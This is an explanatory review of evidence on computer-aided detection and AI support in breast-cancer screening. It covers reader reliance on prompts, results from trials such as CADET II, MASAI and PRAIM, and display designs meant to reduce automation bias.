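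The argument that relying on prompts is reasonable is less convincing when a reader stops examining the films properly, or dismisses a clearly suspicious mass because it has no prompt. A mass with a spiky edge is strong evidence of cancer, and the absence of a prompt should not outweigh it. To tell reasonable from unreasonable reliance, researchers would have to compare the weight readers gave the software's output with the weight it deserved for that kind of sign. Most experiments so far compare aided with unaided accuracy, which shows whether the software made readers less accurate but not whether they relied on it unreasonably.

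In Hall's report on the British experiment, Clauser warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good AI system might not notice a change in its performance after an update to the AI or the mammography machine. If the system began to miss more cancers, readers who had trusted its low scores the right amount would now trust them too much.

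## Were more cancers found or missed in routine screening?

In routine screening, the older prompts did not help readers find more cancers overall, and one large American comparison suggests that some radiologists found fewer with them. Results with current AI are better. In a Swedish randomised trial, AI-supported reading found about 29% more cancers at screening than reading by two radiologists without AI, and interval cancers did not become more common. But all these totals combine the cancers that the software marked with those it missed, so readers could still have found fewer of the missed ones, as in the experiments.

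### Seven American clinics that adopted CAD

The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium links American clinics' mammogram records to cancer registries, which show who was diagnosed with cancer within a year of screening. Between 1998 and 2002, seven of 43 participating clinics in three states started using the ImageChecker.

| Seven clinics | Before CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
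| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 101 | 132 |
| Biopsies per 1,000 | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 4.15 | 4.20 |

After introducing CAD, the clinics recalled 31 more women in every 1,000 but detected almost no extra cancers. The fall in specificity and the rise in biopsies were far too large to be due to chance. The rise in sensitivity could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32), because only 156 women with cancer had mammograms after the change.

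The same rough calculation used for the British experiments gives a d′ of 2.15 before CAD and 2.13 with it. As in the Italian experiment, the radiologists seem to have become more willing to recall patients without getting better at telling cancers from normal cases. In a statistical model covering all 43 clinics, the area under the ROC curve was lower with CAD (0.87) than without it (0.92, p = 0.005). However, that model relies partly on comparing different clinics, and the 36 that never adopted CAD had older patients and more experienced radiologists. Adjustment may not have removed every such difference.

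The rise in recalls here does not necessarily contradict the British experiments, in which readers with prompts recalled fewer women. CAD programs of the time placed up to four marks on an average screening mammogram, so these radiologists would seldom have seen a sheet with no prompts.

The mix of detected cancers also changed. Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which cancerous cells have not spread beyond a milk duct, rose from 28% of detected cancers before CAD to 37% afterwards (p = 0.049). DCIS often shows up as microcalcifications, which CAD marks most reliably, so the radiologists were probably responding to the prompts. Finding DCIS early may prevent an invasive cancer, but DCIS grows slowly and some cases would never have harmed the woman. Detection of invasive cancers fell from 2.98 to 2.63 per 1,000, a change that could easily be due to chance.

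### One reader with CAD, or two readers without

*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports CADET II, an English trial of CAD as a replacement for the second reader. Researchers randomly assigned 31,057 women at three centres to have their mammograms checked by two readers, by a single reader with CAD, or by both methods. The third group included 28 of every 30 women, so the researchers could compare the two methods on the same films from about 29,000 women.

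| | Two readers | One reader with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, of 227 | 199 | 198 |
| Women recalled | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 21.1% | 18.0% |

One reader with CAD detected about as many cancers as two readers and recalled about five more women per 1,000. The two methods may have found some different cancers. From the counts, both methods must have found at least 170 of the 227, so the two readers may have found up to 29 that the reader with CAD missed, and the reader with CAD may have found up to 28 that the two readers missed. The researchers saw no significant difference in the type of tumour that only one method found.

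The trial is good evidence that one reader with CAD could match two readers at these centres. It is much weaker evidence that the prompts helped, because no woman's mammograms were read by just one reader without CAD. The researchers concluded that CAD could improve detection by a single reader, but that follows only if one reader without CAD would have found fewer cancers than two at these centres. This is likely, but the trial did not measure it.

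The sensitivities of about 87% are also too high. Two readers missed 28 of the 227 cancers, or about one for every 1,000 women. In England, about 3 in every 1,000 women screened have an interval cancer before their next invitation, so the 227 must leave out most of the cancers that appeared later. The comparison still holds if both methods missed those equally, but the count would not show it if the prompts had led readers to dismiss cancers that the second reader also tended to miss.

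### The same radiologists with and without CAD

CAD spread quickly in the United States after Medicare, the public insurer for older people, began to pay more for it in 2002. By 2012, radiologists were using it for 83% of the consortium's screening mammograms. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) reported that CAD cost more than $400 million a year and asked whether it made radiologists more accurate.

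The study covered 625,625 digital mammograms from 323,973 women. Between 2003 and 2009, 271 radiologists read these mammograms, using CAD for about four-fifths of them. A cancer counted as missed if the radiologist did not recall the woman and it was diagnosed within 12 months of the mammogram, or before her next screening if that came sooner.

| | Without CAD (95% interval) | With CAD (95% interval) |
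|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all radiologists | 87.3% (84.5–89.7) | 85.3% (83.6–86.9) |
| Specificity, all radiologists | 91.4% (90.6–92.0) | 91.6% (91.0–92.2) |
| Sensitivity, 107 who read both ways | 89.6% (86.0–93.1) | 83.3% (81.0–85.6) |
| Specificity, same 107 | 89.6% (88.6–91.1) | 90.7% (89.8–91.7) |

For all radiologists, neither difference was significant, and the detection rate was 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms both with and without CAD. Excluding each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results, so inexperience with the software does not explain the lack of benefit. Radiologists again detected more DCIS with CAD, 1.2 cases per 1,000 against 0.9 (p = 0.03), which makes the similar shift at the seven clinics more believable. Their sensitivity for DCIS did not rise, perhaps because undetected DCIS seldom causes symptoms within a year, so it is rarely recorded as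 a miss.

The first two rows compare partly different groups of radiologists. Of the 271 radiologists, 82 always used CAD and 82 never did. If those who never used it were better at reading mammograms, CAD would look worse than it is. Lehman and colleagues therefore also analyzed only the 107 who had read mammograms both with and without CAD, using a form of logistic regression that compares each radiologist's decisions under the two conditions.

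The odds ratio for detecting a cancer with CAD was 0.53 (95% interval 0.29 to 0.97). With CAD, radiologists caught about 5 cancers for each one they missed, compared with 8.6 without it. The odds ratio therefore doesn't mean that they found half as many cancers. From a starting sensitivity of 89.6%, the interval implies that the loss could be anywhere from 0.3 to 18 percentage points.

A stricter recall threshold explains little of the fall in sensitivity. Specificity rose by only about one point, and by the bell-curve calculation, a threshold shift of that size would have lowered sensitivity to about 88%, but it fell to 83%. These radiologists therefore appear to have become worse at telling cancers from normal cases when they used CAD.

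The comparison is limited by the small number of mammograms read without CAD. The 107 radiologists read 45,990 this way, an average of 430 each, and 337,572 with CAD. At the study's overall rate of five cancers per 1,000 mammograms, the 45,990 would include about 230 cancers, or two per radiologist. The radiologists would have missed about 24 of these at their unaided rate and about 39 at their rate with CAD, so the finding depends on a difference of roughly 15 cancers. That difference probably comes from a minority of the radiologists, since half of them used CAD for at least 93% of their mammograms.

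Comparing each radiologist's results with and without CAD also doesn't account for differences between the women screened. Some radiologists worked at one clinic with CAD and another without, and the clinics could have had different patients or equipment. In the study as a whole, 73% of the mammograms read with CAD came a year after the woman's previous one, compared with 58% of those read without it. A cancer that has had two years to grow is usually easier to see than one that has had only a year, so radiologists without CAD may have had easier cancers to find.

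Lehman and colleagues adjusted for age, ethnicity and time since the last mammogram, but their description of the same-radiologist analysis does not list breast density or examination year as adjustments. Density was not recorded for 40% of all mammograms read without CAD, compared with 14% of those read with it. If many radiologists read without CAD in the earlier years and with it later, other changes over time could look like an effect of CAD. The researchers add that radiologists might have chosen CAD for the more difficult mammograms, and advise caution because this was a subgroup analysis.

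A loss of 6.3 points is also hard to reconcile with the experiments. If the software missed a quarter of the cancers, as it did in the UK trial, and prompts made no difference to the rest, readers would have to lose 25 points on the missed cancers to produce that overall loss. That is as large as the biggest gap between the two groups in the 2004 experiments. In Taplin's study, the loss on unmarked cancers was about 7 points. If a quarter of all cancers were unmarked, that would lower overall sensitivity by about 2 points, which matches the non-significant difference for all 271 radiologists. A small loss with CAD is plausible, but chance or differences between the women probably account for much of the 6.3-point loss.

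### A randomised trial of present AI

The strongest evidence on current AI in routine screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that compared AI-supported screening with standard reading by two radiologists. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 105,915 women randomly assigned between April 2021 and December 2022. The AI group had 53,043 women and the comparison group had 52,872, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

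The software was Transpara, the system from the Dutch eye-tracking study. According to Lund University, it had two jobs:

1. It gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it.
2. It marked suspicious findings on the mammogram for the radiologists, who decided whether to recall the woman.

| | Two radiologists without AI (95% interval) | AI-supported reading (95% interval) |
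|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) |

The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported reading left too many cancers to appear between screening rounds, known as interval cancers. The researchers decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out a 20% higher rate of these cancers. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI-supported reading met the standard.

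The trial did not establish that AI-supported screening reduces cancer diagnoses in the following years (p = 0.41), although ecancer describes it as reducing them by 12%. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer interval cancers larger than two centimetres (38 against 48). These counts are encouraging, but they overlap because large tumours are usually invasive, and the researchers present them only descriptively.

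The evidence that AI-supported reading found more cancers at screening is much stronger. The sensitivities and interval cancer rates imply about 338 screen-detected cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. This agrees with the 29% increase that ecancer reports from an earlier analysis of the trial. A rough 95% interval for the increase, based on these counts, is 9% to 51%. ecancer also reports that radiologists did 44% less reading, so extra human attention cannot explain the increase.

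The rise in sensitivity is harder to interpret. AI-supported reading detected about 76 more cancers but led to only about 11 fewer interval cancers. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms before the next screening, interval cancers should have fallen by much more than 11. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have been found at a later screening or never have come to light. Finding a cancer one round earlier may well help the woman, but detecting slow-growing cancers raises sensitivity even if it prevents no interval cancers, because each one is added to both the cancers found and the total. The trial counted about 420 cancers in the AI-supported group and 355 in the other, although the groups were nearly the same size.

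MASAI is good evidence that this way of using AI can raise cancer detection without adding false recalls. It is poor evidence about how AI marks affect readers, because the AI group also had risk scores and, for many women, one radiologist instead of two. If the software failed to recognise a cancer, that cancer could go unmarked and be seen by only one radiologist. Had interval cancers increased, the trial could not have shown whether the cause was readers following wrong advice or the lack of a second radiologist. Interval cancers did not increase, but a benefit from the marks could have offset harm from either cause.

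The trial also leaves open whether AI helps weaker readers more than stronger ones. Clinical Services Journal's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* notes that the trial's radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. According to Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, they worked across four Swedish sites with one brand of mammography machine and one AI product, and the results cover a single screening round.

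### Larger numbers without random assignment

MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported screening to have reported results when AuntMinnieEurope covered it in early 2026. The article is headlined *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, but it describes a comparable number of interval cancers. The German PRAIM study was more than four times as large but did not assign women at random. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that study, which compared readings by two radiologists with AI support to readings by two radiologists without it.

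*Application of ultrasound in combination with other methods in gynecological disease*, a review that summarises the results, reports that 260,739 of the 463,094 women had AI-supported reading. The detection rate in that group was 6.7 per 1,000, 17.6% higher than in the other group, and the recall rate was lower. Because both groups had two readers, PRAIM comes closer than MASAI to isolating what the software adds. But the women were not randomly assigned, so those in the AI group may have had more cancers to find, or cancers that were easier to see. At least one of the paper's authors is affiliated with Vara, the company behind the software.

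The increase is in line with the 13.8% among Korean breast radiologists in AI-STREAM, and with the rise among general radiologists in the American deployment, who also had help from specialists. In studies of different products in several countries, readers with AI detected more cancers, whereas clinics that adopted the older CAD detected hardly any more. But the detection rate counts only the women whose cancers readers found, so it can rise even if readers miss more cancers among the women whom the software wrongly cleared.

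### What an overall gain can hide

Cancers that both the software and the reader miss are found later, as interval cancers or at the next screening round. Interval cancers are an imprecise measure of readers' mistakes, because most were not visible at screening. If the English proportions applied to the 93 or so interval cancers in MASAI's comparison group, only about 19 would have been visible at screening, and most readers could have detected six or seven of them. If AI support doubled the number of these easily detectable cancers that readers missed, the total number of interval cancers would rise by about 7%, well within the trial's margin of uncertainty.

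Checking whether the AI had marked each interval cancer would not establish whether it changed the reader's decision, because routine records don't show what the reader would have decided without it.

An overall rise in cancer detection could hide a large loss on the cancers that AI misses. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI misses 100 of 1,000 cancers. Using AI lowers readers' detection rate by 30 percentage points on those 100, about as much as in the British experiment of 2026, and raises it by 5 points on the other 900. Readers would then miss 30 more cancers in the first group but find 45 more in the second, so the total found would rise by 15.

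| Cancers | Recalled without AI | Recalled with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 marked by the AI | 720 (80%) | 765 (85%) | +45 |
| 100 missed by the AI | 50 (50%) | 20 (20%) | −30 |
| All 1,000 | 770 (77%) | 785 (78.5%) | +15 |

Sensitivity rises by 1.5 points, which a screening service could reasonably be satisfied with, but 30 women whose cancers a reader would have caught are now not recalled. These missed cancers can't be seen in the detection rate because it includes only the net gain of 15 cancers.

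The balance depends on how often the AI misses a cancer. If m is the share it misses:

net change = 5 × (1 − m) − 30 × m

The net effect is zero when 5 = 35m, which gives a miss rate m of one in seven, or about 14%. A miss rate of 5% would give a net gain of 3.25 points. A rate of 25%, as in the UK trial of the old ImageChecker, would give a net loss of 3.75 points. The break-even rate also depends on how far readers follow wrong advice. In the British experiment, a stricter threshold could not explain roughly 12 points of the loss. If wrong advice caused a loss of only 12 points, the AI could miss up to 29% of cancers (5/17) before the net effect turned negative.

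For the break-even calculation, the miss rate should cover only cancers that a reader has some chance of finding, but studies seldom report that figure. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a Google system on 115,973 past mammograms from five NHS screening services. The system flagged 54% of the cancers diagnosed over the following 39 months and missed 46%, far more than one in seven. But the first human readers had recalled only 44% of the same cancers, presumably because many were too small to see or had not yet formed. Readers' detection rate can't fall by 30 points on cancers that nobody would have recalled anyway.

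MASAI's overall figures don't show whether AI support made readers less likely to detect the cancers that the AI missed. If the AI also missed one cancer in ten, and the 6.7-point rise in sensitivity is accurate, readers' sensitivity could have stayed the same for those cancers and risen by about 7 points for the others. It could also have fallen by 30 points for the missed cancers and risen by about 11 points for the others.

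Accepting this trade is reasonable if every woman faces the same risk that the AI will miss her cancer, because each would then have a slightly better chance of detection with AI than without it. The trade is harder to justify if the missed cancers are mainly in women with a particular kind of tumour or breast tissue. In MASAI, sensitivity rose by similar amounts across age groups and levels of breast density, but only for invasive cancers, not in situ ones. The study of Google's system found no systematic differences between demographic groups, but it measured the AI's accuracy and not how readers responded when the AI was wrong.

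## Which ways of showing computer advice reduce the harm?

In experiments, volunteers with no medical training missed fewer cancers when they had to search an image before seeing any prompts, and when the display never labelled an image as clear. Small groups of professional readers did better with marks that appeared only on request, and with maps explaining the software's advice. None of these methods clearly reduces the harm from a blank prompt sheet, the condition in which readers did worst in 2004.

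| Remedy | What it acts on | Who tested it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search first, prompts afterwards | Early distraction by prompts | Lay volunteers only | More misses of correctly marked cancers |
| Marks on request | Judgement of doubtful areas | 4 radiologists, 5 non-radiologists | No help with overlooked cancers |
| Larger prompts for stronger evidence | Weight given to each prompt | 8 NHS readers | Large false prompts may persuade |
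| Strong warnings | Trust in the prompts | Lay volunteers only | People may ignore good advice |
| Messages beside the image | Distraction by marks | Lay volunteers only | No location for the suspected cancer |
| Heat maps | Checking of advice | 6 breast radiologists | Little to show when the AI sees nothing |
| Lower threshold for marking | Number of unmarked cancers | 7 radiologists, indirectly | More false marks |

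### Searching before the prompts appear

A prompt that appears together with the image can draw the eye before the reader has searched the rest. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) tested whether holding prompts back would help. Twenty volunteers, aged 19 on average, looked at 1,000 mammograms in each of two sessions, and a tenth of the images contained a pasted-in tumour. A red box correctly marked 60 of the 100 cancers. Another 20 had a box in the wrong place, and 20 had no box.

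In one session, the boxes appeared with the images. In the other, volunteers first said whether they saw a cancer, then saw the image again with any box and answered a second time. Searching before seeing any box lowered the miss rate from 29% to 21%, with no significant change in false alarms.

Volunteers who searched first did clearly better on cancers with a box in the wrong place, but the difference was not significant for cancers with no box. They missed more of the correctly boxed cancers, 11% compared with 6%. Kunar suggests that once people had decided there was no cancer, they tended to stick to that decision when a box appeared.

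Some of the improvement may not have come from finding more tumours. Volunteers answered only yes or no, so a correct "yes" does not prove they had found the tumour. Kunar thinks some saw a misplaced box and assumed the software had found something they had missed. Second answers took about half a second on average, compared with 1.25 seconds for first answers, which left little time for a new search. In a clinic, the equivalent would be recalling a woman with cancer because of a harmless shadow.

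Whether searching first helps overall also depends on how often the software is right. The paper does not explain whether its overall miss rates give equal weight to the three kinds of cancer or count every cancer once. With equal weights, searching first lowered misses by an average of 14.5 points on the cancers that the software got wrong. Counting every cancer once, the figure is 27.5 points. Misses of correctly boxed cancers rose by 5 points, so gains and losses would cancel when the software correctly marked:

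14.5 / (14.5 + 5) = 74% of cancers, or 27.5 / (27.5 + 5) = 85%

If the software correctly marked 90% of cancers, the same changes would lead readers to miss two or three more in every hundred. This assumes that half of the software's failures are misplaced prompts and half are missing prompts, as in the experiment.

### An instruction and an enforced order

The British readers in the 2004 study had also been told to look at the films first, yet those with prompts recalled fewer of the cancers that the software had missed. Their prompts were on a paper copy in front of them, so they could have glanced at it early. Kunar's program did not rely on the volunteers' discipline, because it withheld the boxes until they pressed a key.

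But an enforced order might not have prevented the largest loss in the 2004 study, on cancers where the sheet was blank, because Kunar found no clear benefit for cancers without a box. The studies also made different comparisons. Alberdi and colleagues compared aided with unaided readers, while Kunar compared two ways of giving people the same aid.

For that reason, Kunar's results don't show whether readers search less carefully when they know prompts will follow. She argues that the results count against this "safety net" effect because people who searched first did better overall. But those people could still have searched less carefully than people with no aid. Kunar herself cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people covered less of the image in a first search before prompts than when no prompts would follow.

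A screening service could go further and lock the first decision, so that a reader could never cancel a recall because a prompt was missing. This would enforce the rule that the FDA already sets for readers, but it would also stop them from cancelling unnecessary recalls of healthy women. In the Swedish study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, a lock would have kept 57 women with cancer and 111 healthy women on the recall list. In ordinary screening, where cancer is far rarer, healthy women would make up a much larger share of those kept on the list by the lock.

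Kunar proposes a different safeguard against readers dismissing correct prompts, in which a third person could review cases where a prompt appears after the first reading. This would have been impractical with the older software, because the version that Gilbert and colleagues used marked 64% of normal cases. More than 6,000 of every 10,000 women would have needed another review.

### Marks that appear only on request

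Readers who can choose whether to see prompts may often choose not to. In another experiment, Kunar asked 20 volunteers after each first answer whether they wanted to check the image with CAD. They did so in only 34% of trials, and about as often when there was a cancer as when there wasn't. Compared with seeing the prompts from the start, the choice raised misses from 26% to 32% but lowered false alarms from 30% to 17%.

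The volunteers may have requested few prompts partly because they were bored. Kunar discarded 14% of the data, mostly because people had answered within a fifth of a second, too fast to have examined the image. A radiologist responsible for a patient might ask for help more often. However, Kunar notes that readers in a 2013 study by Hupse and colleagues also made limited use of prompts on request.

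A more selective kind of request, in which readers asked about one area at a time, produced better results with people who could read mammograms. Samulski and colleagues (2010), in *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, built a workstation on which readers clicked on an area that worried them. If the software had marked that area, it showed an outline and a malignancy score, coloured from yellow for low suspicion to red for high. Readers could not display all the marks at once. The system was meant to help them judge areas they had already noticed, which ordinary prompts do poorly.

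Four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists with some skill in reading mammograms each read 120 cases with and without the system. The cases included 40 cancers, all masses that the original readers had missed. Samulski and colleagues measured the share of cancers that readers located correctly, averaged over recall thresholds at which readers would recall up to 10% of the normal cases.

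| Readers | Without marks | With marks on request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 non-radiologists | 25.2% | 39.2% |
| 4 radiologists | 24.9% | 29.3% |
| All 9 | 25.1% | 34.8% |

The nine readers' gain as a group was significant (p = 0.012), and because the measure covers a range of thresholds, a change in readers' strictness can't explain it. But most of the gain came from the non-radiologists, who had also practised on more cases beforehand. Three of the four radiologists improved, and one fell from 30.2% to 25.7%. Even if all four had improved, the researchers' statistical test could not have given a significant result for so small a group.

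With the system, average reading time rose only slightly, from 84.7 to 85.9 seconds overall and from 70.0 to 72.8 seconds among the radiologists. Readers also avoided many distractions, since they never opened about half of the 546 false marks. However, they neither opened nor reported an average of 5 of the 41 correct marks, which ordinary prompts would have shown them. Samulski and colleagues suggest displaying the most suspicious unopened marks once the reader has finished.

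Showing marks on request might even make a missing prompt more persuasive, because a reader who clicks on a doubtful shadow and sees no mark may take that as reassurance about the very area that worried them. The software missed 7 of the 40 cancers, but the paper does not report how readers did on those seven.

Samulski and colleagues also did not test ordinary prompts on the same readers. They cite an earlier experiment with similar cases, in which prompts did not significantly help readers with limited training. Kunar reports that Hupse and colleagues did compare the two methods directly and found marks shown on request more effective than ordinary prompts for masses, although their test set had many cancers and showed some mammograms more than once.

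A computer can also combine its score with the reader's rating after the reader has finished. Samulski and colleagues took a weighted average of the reader's suspicion and the software's score for each area the reader had reported. The radiologists would have reached 32.7% this way, compared with 29.3% when they used the marks themselves. Most of that difference came from the radiologist who had got worse, who would have reached 37.0%. This method keeps the marks from distracting readers, but it gives unmarked areas a software score of zero, so a missing mark still lowers the combined score for a cancer.

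### Showing how strong the evidence is

A score or a larger prompt can help readers decide which marks deserve attention, but it may also make a wrong mark more convincing when the software rates it highly. Gilbert and colleagues studied prompts that grew with the software's estimate of the likelihood of cancer. Their eight NHS readers recorded any abnormalities before looking at the prompts.

| Largest prompt | Cancers recalled, small prompt | Cancers recalled, large prompt | Normal cases recalled, small prompt | Normal cases recalled, large prompt |
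|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 71% (17 of 24) | 94% (49 of 52) | 5% (14 of 275) | 10% (19 of 197) |
| Microcalcifications | 79% (11 of 14) | 68% (13 of 19) | 3% (2 of 72) | 45% (5 of 11) |

Larger prompts were associated with more recalls of both cancers and normal cases for masses, but only of normal cases for microcalcifications. The readers may have responded to the size of the prompt, or the software may have given its largest prompts to areas that also looked most suspicious to people. Gilbert and colleagues found no significant link between prompt size and tumour size, but this doesn't rule out the second explanation, because a small tumour can look more malignant than a large one. They acknowledge that separating the two explanations would require rereading all the films with prompts of a single size.

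Showing readers numbers creates a different problem. In the 2022 experiment *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, researchers asked 28 radiologists, only three of whom specialised in mammography, to estimate the chance of cancer in a mammogram they could not see. The researchers told them the share of women with cancer, the shares of cancers and of normal cases that the software flagged, and the software's verdict on the mammogram.

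In one of the combinations, 0.5% of women had cancer and the software flagged 95% of cancers and 5% of normal cases. The correct estimate after a positive verdict was then:

(0.005 × 0.95) / (0.005 × 0.95 + 0.995 × 0.05) = 8.7%

Across all the combinations, the radiologists overestimated the chance of cancer by an average of 30 percentage points. They paid too little attention to how rare cancer was. Their estimates were above zero even when software that flagged every cancer had cleared the mammogram, which meant there was no chance of cancer. A group of 25 lay people made similar errors and often chose to recall women who were almost certainly healthy.

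These errors would cause unnecessary recalls, not missed cancers, so misreading probabilities is unlikely to explain the harm from missing prompts. But they are a good reason not to expect readers to work out the chance of cancer from a set of error rates. A display could do the calculation for them, provided it used the cancer rate among the women being screened.

Even a single number can mislead if readers misunderstand what it measures. In the British AI experiment of 2026, a score of 35% may have reassured readers about a healthy woman's films, although a true 35% chance of cancer would be a strong reason to recall her. Either the score was not a probability of cancer or the readers did not treat it as one. A label giving the share of women with that score who turn out to have cancer would be harder to misunderstand.

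### Warnings that the software can fail

A mild warning seems to have no effect on errors. Kunar and Watson (2023) tested one in the first of three experiments in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*. They told half of 40 volunteers that prompts greatly helped people find cancers, and the other half that prompts were "likely to cause you to miss a cancer" if used incorrectly. The two groups made about the same number of errors.

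The second experiment used much stronger wording. Half of another 40 volunteers read that the prompts were often incorrect and were told, "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them". The other half read that the prompts were accurate and were told to use them. When a box was in the wrong place, the warned group missed fewer cancers than the other group (p = 0.04) and raised fewer false alarms (p = 0.03). The two groups did equally well on correctly boxed cancers, apparently because the warned group could not fully ignore the boxes.

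Cancer was present in half of those images. When Kunar and Watson repeated the experiment with cancer in a tenth of the images, the warning still reduced false alarms but not misses. It did not significantly reduce misses of cancers with no box in either version, which is unsurprising because people who are told to ignore the boxes are not told how to treat an image without one.

The benefit of the warning is also uncertain because every volunteer received either a warning or encouragement, and none received neutral instructions. The difference could come partly from encouragement making people rely on the boxes more. A clinic could also hardly use this warning, because there is little point in buying prompts and then telling readers to disregard them.

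Training can be more specific than a warning. Gilbert and colleagues trained their readers for two months, using practice sets in which the share of cancers fell from 25% to 5%, so that readers would learn to dismiss false prompts when cancer was rare. The readers later recalled 29 of 193 cancers that had no prompt in the right place, which the researchers take as evidence that missing prompts did not mislead them. But the same readers did not read the films without the software, and they might have recalled more than 29 if they had.

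Practice sets with few cancers contain very few that the software misses, so readers could learn from them to trust a blank prompt sheet. To teach readers not to rely on blank sheets, a trainer would have to include many unmarked cancers and show readers afterwards which ones they had missed. This would test fairly directly Taplin's advice that readers should learn which signs the software tends to miss.

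### Messages beside the image

If prompts do harm because they draw attention, a message next to the mammogram should do less harm than a mark on it. Patterson and Kunar (2024) tested this in *The message matters* with 152 volunteers in four groups. Each volunteer looked at 300 mammograms, 30 of them with cancer. The software flagged 20 of the cancers and 90 of the 270 normal mammograms.

| Group | Message on flagged images | Message on other images |
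|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Cancer Present" | None |
| 2 | "Cancer Likely" | None |
| 3 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| 4 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

Even without the marks, people across the four groups missed more of the cancers that the software had not flagged and raised more false alarms on normal images that it had flagged. With no marks to distract them, they must have been responding to the advice itself.

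Volunteers missed more cancers when every image had a message than when only flagged images did. The extra misses were concentrated among the cancers the software had failed to flag. Explicitly telling volunteers that there was no cancer therefore seems to have done more harm than showing no message. The first group missed the fewest cancers overall, and the groups did not differ significantly in false alarms.

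The effect of softer wording is less clear. The gap between flagged and unflagged cancers was smaller with "likely" than with "present", but the second group missed more of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones. That reversal, which Patterson and Kunar could not explain, would shrink the average gap without meaning that people had used the advice more sensibly. The experiment had no group without messages, so it can rank the four designs but can't show whether any was better than no software.

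The harm from showing "Cancer Absent" is the result most relevant to present AI systems. Several of these systems give every examination a score or risk category, and a low score or category is a milder version of that message. Developers could show the category only for suspicious cases. Readers would then lose information that is usually correct and may help them read clearly normal cases faster. It is unknown whether professional readers would also miss fewer cancers.

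### Explanations

An explanation, such as a heat map, gives the reader something to check. In the simulation by Pesapane and colleagues, heat maps halved the rate of automation bias among six breast radiologists. With heat maps, the average radiologist showed automation bias in about 5 of the 30 cases with wrong advice (about 18%), down from about 11.

This is the largest reported reduction in errors among professional readers, but it comes from six people at one centre. A heat map also seems more likely to help readers catch a false alarm than a missed cancer. A reader can dismiss the advice if the colour lies over an ordinary fold of tissue, but if the AI has found nothing suspicious, the map may leave the cancer uncoloured and give no sign that the advice is wrong.

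Readers already tend to dismiss a prompt once they can explain why the software placed it. A map could make their explanations more accurate, but it could also give them a convincing reason to reject a correct prompt.

### How many areas should the software mark?

Taib and colleagues drew a different lesson from their 2026 experiment. Readers handled false marks better than cancers the AI had missed, so the team argued that developers should set AI thresholds to leave fewer cancers unmarked. A lower threshold reduces the number of missing marks that can mislead readers, but it also adds marks to healthy women's films. An invented example with 10,000 women, 80 of whom have cancer, illustrates this trade-off.

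| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked | 90% | 95% |
| Normal cases marked | 20% | 50% |
| Unmarked cancers | 8 | 4 |
| Healthy women with marks | 1,984 | 4,960 |
| Marked women who have cancer | 1 in 29 | 1 in 66 |

The lower threshold marks four more cancers. If a missing mark lowers readers' sensitivity by 32 percentage points, as in the British experiment, readers would recall about one more of those four women. If only 12 of the 32 points were due to the missing mark, they would recall one more woman with cancer for about every 20,000 women screened.

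For every 10,000 women screened, nearly 3,000 additional healthy women would have marks on their mammograms. Readers in the British experiment took a median of 25 seconds on cases with no marks and 34 seconds on cases with four or more. If each newly marked case took nine seconds longer, reading would take about seven and a half hours more per 10,000 women. This estimate is probably too high, since many of these cases would have only one or two marks.

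False recalls could be a bigger problem than lost time. Gilbert and colleagues found that recall was five percentage points higher for marked normal cases than for unmarked ones. If the marks caused all of that difference, marking 3,000 more women would lead to about 150 more false recalls. The true number is likely to be smaller, partly because extra marks from a current system would carry low scores. But a low score might also reassure the reader about a faint cancer, so the extra correct marks might help less than the calculation assumes.

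The best threshold may differ by type of abnormality. Zheng found that missing prompts did more harm for microcalcifications and false prompts did more harm for masses, which favours a lower threshold for microcalcifications and a higher one for masses. High sensitivity also seems to bring fewer false marks for microcalcifications. At the settings Gilbert and colleagues used, the software marked about 98% of microcalcifications with 1.0 false marks per case, compared with 85% of masses with 1.5.

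Showing marks only on request would make a low threshold easier to tolerate. Samulski and colleagues allowed two false marks per image because they expected readers to leave many of the marks unopened. Clinics usually allow about 0.5 false marks per image for masses. The approach worked better for some readers than for others, and one of the four radiologists opened about three-quarters of the false marks.

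### Software that finds what readers miss

People and software tend to miss the same cancers, so software with a higher overall sensitivity helps little if the extra cancers it marks are ones that readers already find. The share of readers' misses that the software marks is a more useful measure. In the UK trial, the software marked 75% of all cancers but 42% (314 of 741) of those that readers missed. A service choosing between two products could test both on cancers that its readers had missed.

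Software tuned to those cancers might leave more of the easy ones unmarked. In the invented example by Strigini and colleagues, this would do little harm because readers find most easy cancers without the software. The benefit would still depend on whether readers accepted the extra correct prompts, and readers in the trial often did not accept such prompts.

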